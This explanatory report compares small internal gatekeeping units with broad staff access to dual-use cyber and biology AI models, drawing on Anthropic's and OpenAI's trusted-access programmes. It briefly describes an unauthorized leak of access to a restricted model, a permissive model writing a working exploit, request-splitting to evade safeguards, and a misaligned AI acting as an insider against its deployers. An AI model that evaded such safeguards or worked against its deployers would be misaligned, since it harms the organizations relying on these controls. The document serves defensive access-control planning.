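# Internal gatekeeping units for dangerous AI capabilities in organizations that use AI

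## What an internal gatekeeping unit is and what it is compared with

An internal gatekeeping unit is a team inside an organization that controls which of its staff may use the most dangerous abilities of an AI model. Some models can now do serious work in cybersecurity and biology, and much of that work is useful to both defenders and attackers. An organization with access to such a model can limit access to a few vetted people, or it can give staff broad access and check what they do with it.

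Suppose an insurance company has 5,000 employees, including 600 programmers who write much of its software and a security team of 30. Eight people on the security team work full time attacking the company's own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. An AI company has just approved the insurer to use a model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The security team wants access, and so do many of the programmers, since the flaws are in their code. Nobody in the claims department has asked yet. Someone at the insurer has to decide which employees may prompt the model.

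The AI company here is the *developer*, the company that trained the model and decides who may use it. The insurer is a *deploying organization*, an organization whose staff use the model. A developer is also a deploying organization when its staff use its own models. An employee has *direct access* if she can write any prompt and see the model's raw output. She has *mediated access* if she submits a request, someone else operates the model, and she receives a finished result.

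### Three forms of the unit, and the alternative

The insurer could give the model only to its eight attackers, who would choose what to test. A programmer worried about the payment code she wrote last month would have no way to ask about it, and would learn something about it only if the attackers happened to test it and told her what they found.

The unit could instead approve other people's use. The programmer applies, naming the code and perhaps how many weeks she needs, and the unit approves or refuses. If approved, she uses the model directly and sees any working attack it writes. The unit controls who gets access, but it knows little about what she types afterwards unless it also reads the logs.

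Or the unit could give her mediated access by running the request for her. She sends the code, a member of the unit prompts the model and checks the output, and she gets back a report on the flaw and how to fix it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allows nearly the same arrangement between a security firm and its client under its *Cyber Verification Program*, which approves people for security work. A firm with the right approval may use the model for a client, provided the client gets only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed and "never prompts the model or sees its raw output".

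The alternative to all of these is broad direct access, in which the insurer lets its 600 programmers, or even all 5,000 employees, prompt the model themselves. The insurer could still monitor them with logs, identity checks and *safety classifiers*, which are separate programs that read prompts and answers and flag or block the dangerous ones. The options differ mainly in whether the insurer screens people before they can prompt the model or screens each request as it arrives.

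Computer security has an old rule for such choices, *least privilege*, but both sides can appeal to it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as limiting users to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". If a programmer's tasks include fixing flaws in her own code, access to a model that finds them is arguably part of that minimum. Anthropic recommends a middle course to approved organizations. It reserves the more permissive levels of access for people whose job is to attack systems, suggests a milder level for the rest of the security team and for developers and others who do security-related work, and recommends neither for everyone else. At the insurer, that might mean eight people with the more permissive access and a few hundred with the milder level. Anthropic also advises treating these permissions "like any other privileged access", which suggests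 using *privileged-access management*, the tools and procedures companies use to issue, limit, record and withdraw powerful accounts, such as those of system administrators.

### The developer's choice and the organization's choice

Two decisions stand between the model and the programmer, and it is easy to run them together.

The developer decides whether to give the insurer access to a *restricted model*, which is a model, or a version with relaxed safeguards, that only approved users can have. The developer checks who qualifies through a *trusted-access programme*. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, in which vetted defenders meet fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. If approved, the insurer receives a *grant*, which on most products does nothing by itself. Anthropic's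 *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that Anthropic issues the grant to the organization, and an administrator there must assign it to a group of people. The developer may attach conditions, such as a cap on the number of users, but the insurer chooses the people. Anthropic's Team plans are an exception, because access goes to every user and the organization cannot limit it to some of them.

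A developer can strictly limit which organizations get access to a model without limiting how many people in them can use it. In April 2026, Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model, which it presented as too dangerous to release, to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the head of information security at the firm Contrast Security, thought thousands of people across those companies likely had access. This is an informed guess, but it is plausible because the companies include Microsoft, Apple and Google.

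The organization can also be the stricter of the two. Microsoft limited its employees' use of a different Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, because it was worried about Anthropic's rule of keeping customers' data for at least 30 days (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*). Microsoft's concern wasn't misuse, but it made the same kind of decision as the insurer.

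For a developer's own staff, one company makes both decisions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies sort internal access into tiers according to need and set up a dedicated team to supervise it. Developers also restrict who can reach a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This protects against theft of the whole model and is separate from controlling who may prompt it.

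### What makes a capability dangerous

Companies don't set up special units to control access to ordinary software such as spreadsheets, even though it can be abused. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers only harm severe enough to significantly hurt humanity. It proposes testing the model on tasks that stand in for the harmful act and adding safeguards if it scores above a threshold fixed in advance. An insurer would presumably act on much less severe harm, such as a single crippled hospital traced back to an employee's account.

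These capabilities are *dual-use*, meaning that the same ability serves protection and attack. If they were only dangerous, the developer could block them for everybody and the insurer would have nothing to decide. OpenAI demonstrated this dual use with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. It asked the ordinary GPT-5.5 for a working attack on the flaw and got a block or a refusal, with an offer of safer help such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The version for vetted defenders wrote the attack but would not help run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive of the three, wrote a program for attacking live targets and used it to break into a vulnerable test service set up locally. A security tester needs this ability because nobody knows that a patch works until someone has attacked the patched system, but a thief could use it just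 as well. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.5-Cyber is not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and that its training mainly makes it more permissive.

The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is legitimate. OpenAI treats dual-use activity as abuse when someone carries it out with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or beyond the authorization they have. These criteria depend on the person and on who owns the target, so the code may look identical whether or not the activity is abuse.

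Biological capabilities can also serve both defense and harm. A model that could predict how changes in a virus affect its resistance to vaccines would help a laboratory prepare for new strains, but it could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. The insurer has no use for such a model, but a drug company or a university might. Software owners can sometimes patch a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute, so fast defense is less likely to cancel out the danger in biology than in computing.

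### How misuse can happen

Shah and colleagues use "misuse" for cases where a person deliberately directs the AI to do harm. People who study insiders include more cases. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, covers anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, including contractors and vendors, and it counts careless as well as deliberate harm. The insurer should care about this wider set of cases.

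The obvious route is an employee who wants to do damage, for money or out of a grievance such as a missed promotion. A gate stops him if he is among the 4,992 people outside a unit of eight. It does not stop him if he is in the unit, and that possibility is not idle. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, list six well-known American insiders, among them Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and every one of them had authorized access through the job. Famous spies are a poor sample of insiders in general. They do show that an employer's trust is no guarantee. (The main argument of Pistillo and colleagues is that an AI model can itself be the insider, acting against the wishes of the people who deploy it. A limit on who may prompt the model does little about that.)

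An outsider can also steal an account and pass for an employee. Some of the misuse described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) involved credentials stolen from business customers, and Anthropic finds such misuse hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A gate helps because eight accounts are easier to guard than 600, though it also makes each of the eight more valuable to a thief.

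Some people cause harm without meaning to. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows the rule and ignores it, from accident. A programmer might leave a working attack in a shared folder, or mistype an address and aim the model at a server the company doesn't own. Trained specialists probably make such mistakes less often, and with mediated access the programmer never needs to hold the attack code. But slow gatekeeping can also cause carelessness, because staff who tire of waiting may turn to AI tools the company has not approved (*unsanctioned use*). The insurer may have no logs of that use and no say over it.

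A gatekeeping unit can easily overlook contractors. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and partly by guessing the model's location from leaked knowledge of the company's habits. They reportedly did not use it for attacks, and Anthropic told reporters that it had no evidence of access beyond one supplier's systems, according to The Next Web. A gatekeeping unit at any of the 40 admitted companies would probably have made no difference, because the group seems to have got in through Anthropic's own supplier. A unit controls contractors' access only if whoever keeps the access list includes them and removes them when their contracts end. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "access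 persistence" among seven security risks of letting outside testers near a model, and access can also persist when staff change jobs.

The person who controls the gate may be the one who misuses it. Stix and colleagues fear that leading AI companies could accumulate power undetected through models they use only internally. The insurer's head of security could do nothing on that scale, but he could approve his own requests, or order an attack on a competitor's systems and call it a test. A gate does not prevent this and may make it worse, since fewer people see what happens behind it. *Separation of duties*, under which no one can complete a sensitive task alone, might help. In the example from NIST's *SoD* entry, whoever authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. The *two-person rule* is one version, which requires two authorized people to take part in the action or approve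 it. NIST's *dual authorization* entry adds that each of the two must be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorized step, so even a senior manager does not qualify if he cannot read attack code.

### Where the two sides part

No published study appears to compare gatekeeping units with broad direct access to AI. Official guidance offers little help so far. CISA revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026, but the new AI material that Infosecurity Magazine describes concerns people using AI to manipulate or deceive. Most of the useful evidence comes from intelligence agencies, hospitals, laboratories and corporate computing, which restrict access to secrets, patient records, pathogens and administrator accounts. The comparison is loose because none of these can write new attack code on request, as some AI can.

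How much a gatekeeping unit reduces the risk of misuse depends largely on who the misusers are. If most are thieves with stolen passwords or unhappy people across the workforce, each account the insurer closes removes some risk, and the amount can be calculated. If most are trusted specialists who would be in the unit anyway, shutting out the programmers reduces the risk very little.

The sides also disagree about what a human reviewer adds to automated checks. A colleague may know that the payment server belongs to the insurer and that this programmer works on it, which a classifier may be unable to determine from her prompt. But the colleague also gets tired, goes on holiday and likes to be helpful, while the classifier checks every request. Shah and colleagues list vetted user groups, monitoring by classifiers and manual audits as layers of a single defence. The disagreement therefore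 narrows to whether a gate catches enough extra misuse to be worth having when the classifiers will be running anyway.

It might do so on paper but fail in practice. Access lists grow, exceptions accumulate, and busy approvers start approving every request. Lindner thought the Mythos leak "was bound to happen" and that each addition to the group with access made it more likely. This is an argument for keeping groups small, but it also suggests that small groups tend to grow once useful people ask to join.

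Delay also increases risk, though people disagree about how much. Fortune (2026) describes AI that finds and exploits flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed. If attackers need only hours, a week in the unit's queue leaves a company exposed for that week. But a restricted model can still do a lot of defensive work. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while the model was closed to the general public, though this doesn't show how many people at Mozilla needed access. Lindner draws two lessons from the leak: companies must limit who can reach their most vital systems, and defenders who don't use AI have "no chance, none" of keeping up. Together, these lessons don't settle what access an insurer should give its 600 programmers.

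## What AI developers now require of organizations that use their restricted models

An insurer approved to use a restricted model must still choose which employees may prompt it, and the developer's rules limit that choice to a degree that depends on the level of access. As of December 2026, Anthropic sets no default limit on how many employees may have its lowest level of cyber access, but it restricts higher levels to a named team with a maximum size. OpenAI publishes no maximum for any of its programmes and mostly has customers promise to control access themselves.

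### Anthropic's three tiers

Under rules updated in October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access instead of one. *Defense Access* covers protecting systems, such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. *Red Team Access* covers attacking systems with the owner's permission, including writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). A red team is a group of staff who play the attacker, like the insurer's eight. *Specialized Access* covers authorized attacks on targets such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks.

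All three tiers include the same models, among them Claude Mythos 5.2, but differ in how much the safeguards block. Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. An approval notice that Anthropic (2026) sent to one customer in September, before the tiers existed, also prohibited developing ransomware and stealing data in bulk. The programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a red-team member who asks about dangerous biological viruses faces the same blocks as any other user.

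Many of the insurer's programmers may not need the restricted versions. Anthropic says that its generally available models can already review code, patch known issues and sort through security alerts. The restricted versions matter when the ordinary safeguards interfere with a programmer's work, for example when she wants to confirm that an attacker could use a flaw she has found. The case for giving the insurer's programmers a restricted version depends on how often that happens, which is unknown.

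Defense Access is fairly easy to get. A single researcher can apply with a government photo ID and perhaps a selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. Access was much narrower in April, when only about 40 companies had Mythos. An organization supplies its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and attests that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model without anyone logging in, so anyone who copies the key can use the model too. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys in this tier and will require phishing-resistant login.

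Red Team Access requires more proof. The insurer would need evidence of a serious security programme, which could be the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a current certificate from a standard security audit, or a scheme that has paid outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. It would have to name its testing team and the team's lead, give a rough headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It would also need some evidence of the team's competence, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted report from an earlier test. Specialist testing firms need only one credential in the firm's own name, such as recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw.

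The insurer must also attest to stricter controls, including background checks, accounts on its own domain, devices it controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on, which routes every login through one company account, and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government and has no target time for the review. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed reviews. An applicant who already qualifies for a lower tier can use it while waiting.

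### Caps, named teams and administrators

Anthropic allows up to 75 users in Red Team Access and up to 25 in Specialized Access. An approved organization can add people later without applying again, but in the two upper tiers it may add only people on the team it named in its application. For an insurer with a red team of eight, this rule would matter more than the cap of 75, because the insurer could not give its 67 spare seats to programmers.

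This comes close to requiring a gatekeeping unit of the kind in which a small team uses the model itself, though Anthropic doesn't require the team to take requests from anyone else. The rule also depends on how the organization defines the team. Anthropic asks an in-house red team for its name, lead and approximate size, which leaves some room for a broad definition.

If an organization relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply for access itself. This makes the firm responsible for vetting its own testers, whom it presumably knows better than the client does. The firm then needs further approval before it may use the model for clients.

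Every administrator of the organization counts toward the seat cap, even one who never prompts the model. Suppose a bank has 70 testers and six administrators. The total of 76 exceeds the cap, so every workspace loses its special access until the bank is back within the limit, even if someone is in the middle of a test. Anthropic doesn't explain why it counts administrators, but the obvious reason is that they can add themselves to the approved group at any time. The rule gives the bank a reason to have few administrators, which is good practice anyway, but one careless addition can shut out the whole red team, possibly when the bank badly needs it.

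Anthropic's advice points to Red Team Access for the insurer's eight attackers. Specialized Access is for the few people whose work the model still blocks at that level, and the insurer probably has none. Anthropic suggests Defense Access for developers who do "security or security-adjacent work", but it leaves the insurer to decide which of its 600 programmers fit that description, which is the most disputed part of the decision. At a company that handles medical records and bank details, it could be 40 of them or nearly all.

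### How an administrator assigns the grant

An approved organization that uses Claude through the API, the channel for connecting the company's own software to the model, manages its access on a website called Claude Console. There it divides its use of Claude into workspaces, each with its own members and settings. Together, the Cyber Verification Program's rules and Anthropic's setup instructions describe these steps:

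1. An administrator creates a new workspace or picks an existing one. She cannot use the default workspace.
2. She adds only the people who should have the advanced cyber abilities. For the two upper tiers, the Console displays how many seats the organization is using.
3. She opens the Programs page, selects the card for the approved tier, and switches on access for the workspace.
4. She fixes any requirement that the page marks as unmet. For Red Team and Specialized Access, she has to turn API keys off altogether.
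5. She checks that the Console now counts the workspace as active. It stays inactive until it meets every requirement.

The fourth step, turning off the keys, is important because a seat cap limits how many people have access, but any number of people can share a key. Without this step, an organization could easily exceed the cap by accident.

One administrator can do all of this alone, and the instructions don't require a second person to approve the list of users. An insurer that wants separation of duties has to arrange it itself, for instance by having the head of security approve names and someone in IT enter them.

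On Enterprise plans, which cover staff who use Claude as an application, the administrator attaches the grant to a custom role and assigns that role to a group of employees. Team plans have no such step, so at a 30-person software company the office manager would get access along with the engineers. Team plans qualify only for Defense Access, which limits the harm.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

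OpenAI's Daybreak Trusted Access has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works, and both organizations and individual adults can apply for it. Red is for authorized attacks and controlled research into vulnerabilities, and individuals can't apply for it.

This looks much like Anthropic's two lower tiers, but OpenAI separates the levels partly by model. Blue reduces refusals on somewhat older models, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Only Red reduces refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where Blue users get the same safeguards as the public. Red organizations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, and some have separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which came out in November 2026. If OpenAI keeps to this pattern, Blue approval will cover a shrinking share of its current models.

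The levels also interact on three models released between those two groups (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra). Blue by itself changes nothing on these models, but in a workspace that has Red approval, an employee whom the administrator has enabled only for Blue can get reduced refusals. An administrator who treats Blue as the mild setting for programmers may therefore be reducing refusals for them more than she realizes.

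Approval alone doesn't change how a model responds to users. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells the owner of a workspace to leave Daybreak off by default and turn it on for the roles of approved employees. An employee who signs in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a ChatGPT account must then switch on Daybreak herself before making a request, or she gets the standard refusals. This last step may prevent some accidents, because an approved employee doing ordinary work keeps the ordinary safeguards unless she decides otherwise. It doesn't stop anyone who means harm.

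OpenAI suggests testing the setup by asking the model for a working attack on the React flaw that OpenAI also used to show how its models differ. If the model refuses and offers a scanner instead, the administrator may have missed a setting. OpenAI also advises teams to name one person to run the first task and another to review it. This advice for getting started is the closest Daybreak comes to a two-person rule.

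API access, by contrast, is granted to a project. Once an administrator enables Daybreak for a project, any person or program with that project's key can use it, so a list of approved employees is little help if one of them shares the key. OpenAI reduces this risk for GPT-6 Cyber by accepting API requests, by default, only from network addresses that the customer has listed. This would probably block someone using a stolen key from another country, but probably not a colleague in the same office. Organizations with Red approval must also enforce single sign-on.

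### OpenAI's terms for biology

Organizations that want to do biology with OpenAI's ordinary models can apply through the *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form. The form comes with contract terms that address insiders more directly than anything in the cyber programmes. The customer warrants that it has policies on misconduct, channels for reporting it, and basic controls on insider risk. OpenAI's examples of these controls are periodic access reviews, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks "where appropriate". The customer must also have a named lead who watches for insider threats, responds to them, and oversees access to the programme. It has 24 hours to tell OpenAI about any suspected or actual unauthorized access, misuse or breach of the terms.

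OpenAI's requirement for a named lead falls short of requiring a gatekeeping unit, because OpenAI doesn't say that the lead must approve each user or that the users must be few. A university could appoint its biosafety officer as lead, open the programme to 300 researchers whose work fits the approved purpose, and apparently comply.

The terms also give the customer mixed incentives. If someone misuses the access and a third party sues, the customer may have to cover OpenAI's costs, and OpenAI can end the access without a refund. This gives the customer a good reason to be careful about who gets access. But a customer who discovers misuse has to report it within a day and may lose a tool its researchers depend on, which discourages looking hard for misuse. Making one person responsible for looking should help, as long as that person doesn't also run the project that would lose access.

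### GPT-Rosalind and the weight on trusted access

OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind, its series of more specialized biology models, for research in areas such as drug discovery. The version released in June 2026 shows how much a developer may rely on its customers' choice of users. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treated trusted access as "the primary safeguard". The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But OpenAI chose not to run the automated monitors that can block a dangerous answer in real time, although it uses them for its more widely available flagship models.

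Some monitoring remains, but it works after the fact. OpenAI uses safety classifiers, patterns in account behaviour, information from the customer and sometimes specialist reviewers to find misuse, and it can then restrict or revoke access. Suppose a scientist at an approved drug company asks a series of questions about how a virus spreads. Each is reasonable for someone in his job, so the model answers them all. A week later a reviewer notices that the questions are alarming when read together, and OpenAI cuts him off, but he already has the answers.

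When OpenAI released this model in June, the only barriers to misuse were the model's own training and the decision to give the scientist access. Choosing users carefully therefore matters more than it would if access controls only supplemented real-time checks, as is usually assumed.

The value of these requirements also depends on how dangerous the model is, and the test results are modest. OpenAI rates both GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and the ordinary GPT-5.5 "High" but below "Critical" in biological and chemical capability. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 showed the clearest gain on a test built from 52 laboratory procedures that scientists with doctorates had used themselves. For each procedure, the model had to work out what had gone wrong in three failed attempts. It got 53% right, against 44% for GPT-5.5. A would-be attacker might lack this kind of practical knowledge. On a test of virology troubleshooting,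 it did slightly worse than GPT-5.5, at 51% against 54%. On another test, it picked out the one protein in five that actually binds to its target about 3% of the time, and OpenAI would start to be concerned at 50%. As with GPT-5.5-Cyber, the restricted version differs from the ordinary one more in which requests it will carry out than in its capabilities.

OpenAI requires customers to limit GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to authorized users with a legitimate need, to apply least privilege and insider-risk controls, and to remove people who no longer need access. It does not specify how many users a customer may authorize, so a drug company with 900 biologists could argue, perhaps correctly, that most of them have a legitimate need.

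OpenAI has since divided this access as well, into the two levels described in its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* as of November 2026. *Discovery* is for everyday scientific work and uses the 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. *Research* is for frontier work and includes a 5.5 version and the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only some approved Research organizations can use. The June description therefore shouldn't be applied to every Rosalind model. The newest model has its own safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published on October 30, 2026. In Enterprise workspaces, OpenAI keeps that model off by default for the first two weeks so that administrators can decide who gets it.

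OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced a separate plan in October 2026 under which the lab's principal investigator or another designated lead controls who has access. In a six-person lab, that lead is quite likely to be one of the model's main users too. Separation of duties is supposed to prevent one person from being both gatekeeper and user, but a lab that small may have nobody else who could judge the requests.

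### The programmes side by side

It is unclear whether Google runs an equivalent programme for its own Gemini models. Google's cloud offers Claude under Anthropic's programme, and customers there must get Anthropic's approval and turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

| Programme | Who can get approval | User limit | Controls required | Monitoring | Proof demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced weekly (stricter from December 15) | Data retention and human review of flagged activity, with some exemptions | Identity or business verification; description of the work |
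| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations with an offensive security team | 75, from the named team | Phishing-resistant login, background checks, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls | Same | Evidence of a security programme and a competent team, or a testing firm's credentials |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems | 25, from the named team | Same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | Same | Authority to test such systems, and activities that the Red Team tier doesn't allow; review with the US government |
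| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organizations, governments and individual adults | None published | Internal use only; access off until an administrator enables it | Other safeguards stay in place | Identity or business verification; intended use |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | None published | Same, plus single sign-on; listed network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber over the API | Same; extra safety processing for some projects that don't retain data | Business verification and a separate eligibility decision |
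| OpenAI: biology on ordinary models | Organizations with a biology research purpose | None published | Insider-risk controls, reporting channels, named lead | Customer's lead oversees access; 24-hour notice of misuse | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply; further documents on request |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (June 2026) | Qualified research organizations and government partners | None published | Least privilege, insider-risk controls, removal of users without a need | Review after the fact, without real-time blocking | Legitimate research, sound governance, secure access |

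### What software enforces and what customers promise

Many of the controls in the table depend on the customer's promise to follow them, although software can enforce a rule even when the customer has forgotten it.

Anthropic and OpenAI enforce some access limits through their own systems. Anthropic's September notice ties approval to one organization's ID number, so it doesn't carry over if an employee signs in through a personal workspace. Anthropic's Console applies the approval only to workspaces that an administrator has chosen, counts the seats, and leaves a workspace inactive if its API key settings are wrong. OpenAI's systems exclude Daybreak from default API projects and block access to GPT-6 Cyber for organizations without separate approval.

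These checks cover settings and numbers, but the important rules are often about people. The Console can count twelve users in a workspace, but it has no obvious way to detect that one of them works in marketing and was included because he is the administrator's friend. If the insurer included four favoured programmers with its red team, it would be breaking Anthropic's rules, and quite possibly nothing would happen. Anthropic also mostly has to take the insurer's word when it attests to background checks and confirms that someone approves every test in advance.

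Documents provide some assurance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check against an independent source, such as a public registry, and warns that a screenshot usually isn't enough. This makes it difficult for a fake company to get access. But a genuine security certificate shows only that the insurer ran its systems sensibly in general, not which employees are using Claude this month.

Even the enforced settings depend on accurate records. OpenAI warns that in ChatGPT workspaces, a person can still get a permission from one role when it is off in another. For example, a biologist who moved from the vaccine group to regulatory affairs but stayed on the old group's membership list would still have access to GPT-Rosalind through her old role, even if her new one doesn't include it. OpenAI tells administrators to review every role a person holds, but this is easy to put off.

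The promises have some force. Under OpenAI's biology terms, false information on the application is a material breach of contract, and a large company's lawyers will be reluctant to sign something untrue. The promises help most against an organization that is careless about its controls, and less against an employee who misuses access at an organization that kept every promise.

The developer's own monitoring partly addresses that problem, and Anthropic appears to take it seriously. It requires customers' data to be retained so that it can look for misuse, and it severely limits the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. Yet organizations with an exemption can use the programme internally without data retention. Some of them may have excellent monitoring of their own, but if they don't, Anthropic has less data to check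 for misuse.

### Evidence from practice

Outsiders can't easily tell how well these requirements work, because the two companies' programme rules and setup guides include no figures for approvals, audits, revocations or confirmed misuse. Both companies reserve the right to withdraw access, but these documents don't show whether they have done so. The rate of confirmed misuse per approved user, broken down by the number of approved users at each organization, would be especially helpful for choosing between a small unit and broad access. The developers are well placed to calculate it because they monitor organizations with eight approved users and organizations with hundreds.

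Customers have revealed little about how they manage access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute among the organizations working with the model. It says participating organizations must restrict access to approved users in secure, well-managed environments, but not how many of their scientists can use the model or who approves them.

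One security company has been slightly more specific about who will use its access. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that ArmorCode joined Anthropic's programme in August and that its research and engineering teams will use the access. ArmorCode's plan to include engineers is weak evidence of what an insurer or a bank would do, because ArmorCode sells security products and its engineers are closer to being security staff than most programmers are. It also joined when Anthropic still had a single level of access, with no separate tier for red teams.

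## The case for letting only a small team use the model directly

The argument for a small gatekeeping unit has four premises:

1. The fewer people who can prompt a dangerous model, the fewer who can misuse it.
2. An organization can vet a few people far more carefully than it can vet thousands.
3. If everyone else has to send requests to those few, each request comes with a stated purpose that somebody can check.
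4. Every use of the model has a known author, which makes misuse riskier to attempt and easier to trace.

If these are all true, the insurer should let its eight attackers prompt the restricted model and have its 600 programmers send them requests.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for a similar process, though theirs is for a developer choosing its users, while the insurer is choosing among its own staff. The developer would first decide which uses justify access to a dual-use capability. Each applicant would then submit a statement of intended use for review, as many universities require for dual-use research. The developer would also look into the applicant, much as banks check new customers to keep out money launderers. It might ask for government ID, search lists of known terrorists and read the person's past prompts. After approval, it would keep comparing the person's prompts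 with the stated use. It would also treat a sudden jump in use as a warning sign, as banks do with account activity.

### How well the premises hold up

The insurer already knows who its employees are, so it can skip some of this. A small team lets it look closely at each member. The head of security can read eight people's old test reports, call their former employers, and notice if one of them has started behaving strangely, but couldn't do that for 5,000 people.

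Nuclear plants that had to hire many guards quickly give the vetting premise some support, though not much. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, regulators ordered tighter security at American plants. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, warned that hiring guards in a hurry can weaken background checks and let in an insider. He cited interviews with guards, among other sources, as some evidence that plants were weakening checks in this way. Bunn was replying to Scott Sagan, who had argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards can increase the risk they are hired to reduce. But Bunn pointed out that there was no public data on how strong these effects were, and that a very small group may not have enough people to keep two present at every sensitive task. The insurer's programmers also differ from emergency hires, because the company hired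 them at an ordinary pace and has watched them work for years.

The premise about stated purposes is stronger than it may look. A bare prompt often doesn't show whether it is legitimate, but a request to test the new payment server before Friday's release names a server and a release, and a colleague can find out in two minutes whether they exist. A malicious programmer can still lie about his purpose, but the details he gives have to hold up when a colleague checks them.

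He can also split his request into pieces that each look harmless. Shah and colleagues list this as a way to get around a model's safeguards, and they describe a similar trick in banking, where customers split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 at which banks must report them. (This is now a crime.) A gatekeeping unit has a fair chance of noticing the pattern if the same member handles all of one programmer's requests. If requests go to whoever is free that day, the unit might well miss it.

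The premise about known authors gives the least support for a small unit in particular. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the general point that, as capability rises, each use should have an identifiable person accountable for it, a record, and a way to step in. The insurer can do all that for 600 programmers by giving each of them a personal account and keeping the logs. The unit adds a second person who knows about the request when it is made. That would help most against stolen passwords, since the thief would have to persuade a member of the unit, who might phone the real programmer with a question.

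DeepMind's argument also doesn't require the vetted group to be small. One arrangement that Shah and colleagues describe puts the dangerous capability behind a separate, secured channel for approved users. In another, many people can use the full model, which checks for permission only when someone tries to use a dual-use ability. They note that this could let more people have the capable model. An insurer that vetted all 600 programmers could satisfy everything in their proposal. Justifying a small group takes a further argument based on numbers.

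### An illustrative calculation

Suppose each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of attempting serious misuse of the model, a number invented to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose also that employees act independently and that nobody tries more than once a year.

If each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an attempt in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* users does so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. That is about 39% for 5,000 direct users and about 0.7% for 75, the most that Anthropic allows in Red Team Access. Over ten years, the figures rise to about 99% and 7%. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017), Sagan similarly says of insiders that an incident may be improbable on any particular day and still be likely over time.

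This looks like an overwhelming case for the unit, but it leaves out 4,925 people. They can't prompt the model, but they can still send requests to those who can, and some of those requests will be malicious. Suppose the unit wrongly approves 10% of the malicious ones, and that a member of the unit who attempts misuse always succeeds. The expected number of successful misuses a year is then:

- from the 75 members, 75 × 1/10,000 = 0.0075
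- from everyone else, 4,925 × 1/10,000 × 10% = 0.0493
- in total, about 0.057, or one misuse every 18 years or so

With broad access, all 5,000 employees can try the model directly, so the insurer should expect 0.5 misuse attempts a year. If nothing stopped these attempts, the unit would prevent almost nine-tenths of the misuse. But hardly anyone proposes broad access with no checks. If safety classifiers and other automated checks miss about 11% of attempts, the expected misuse under broad access is 0.5 × 11%, roughly the same as the 0.057 a year with the unit.

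### Which assumptions change the result

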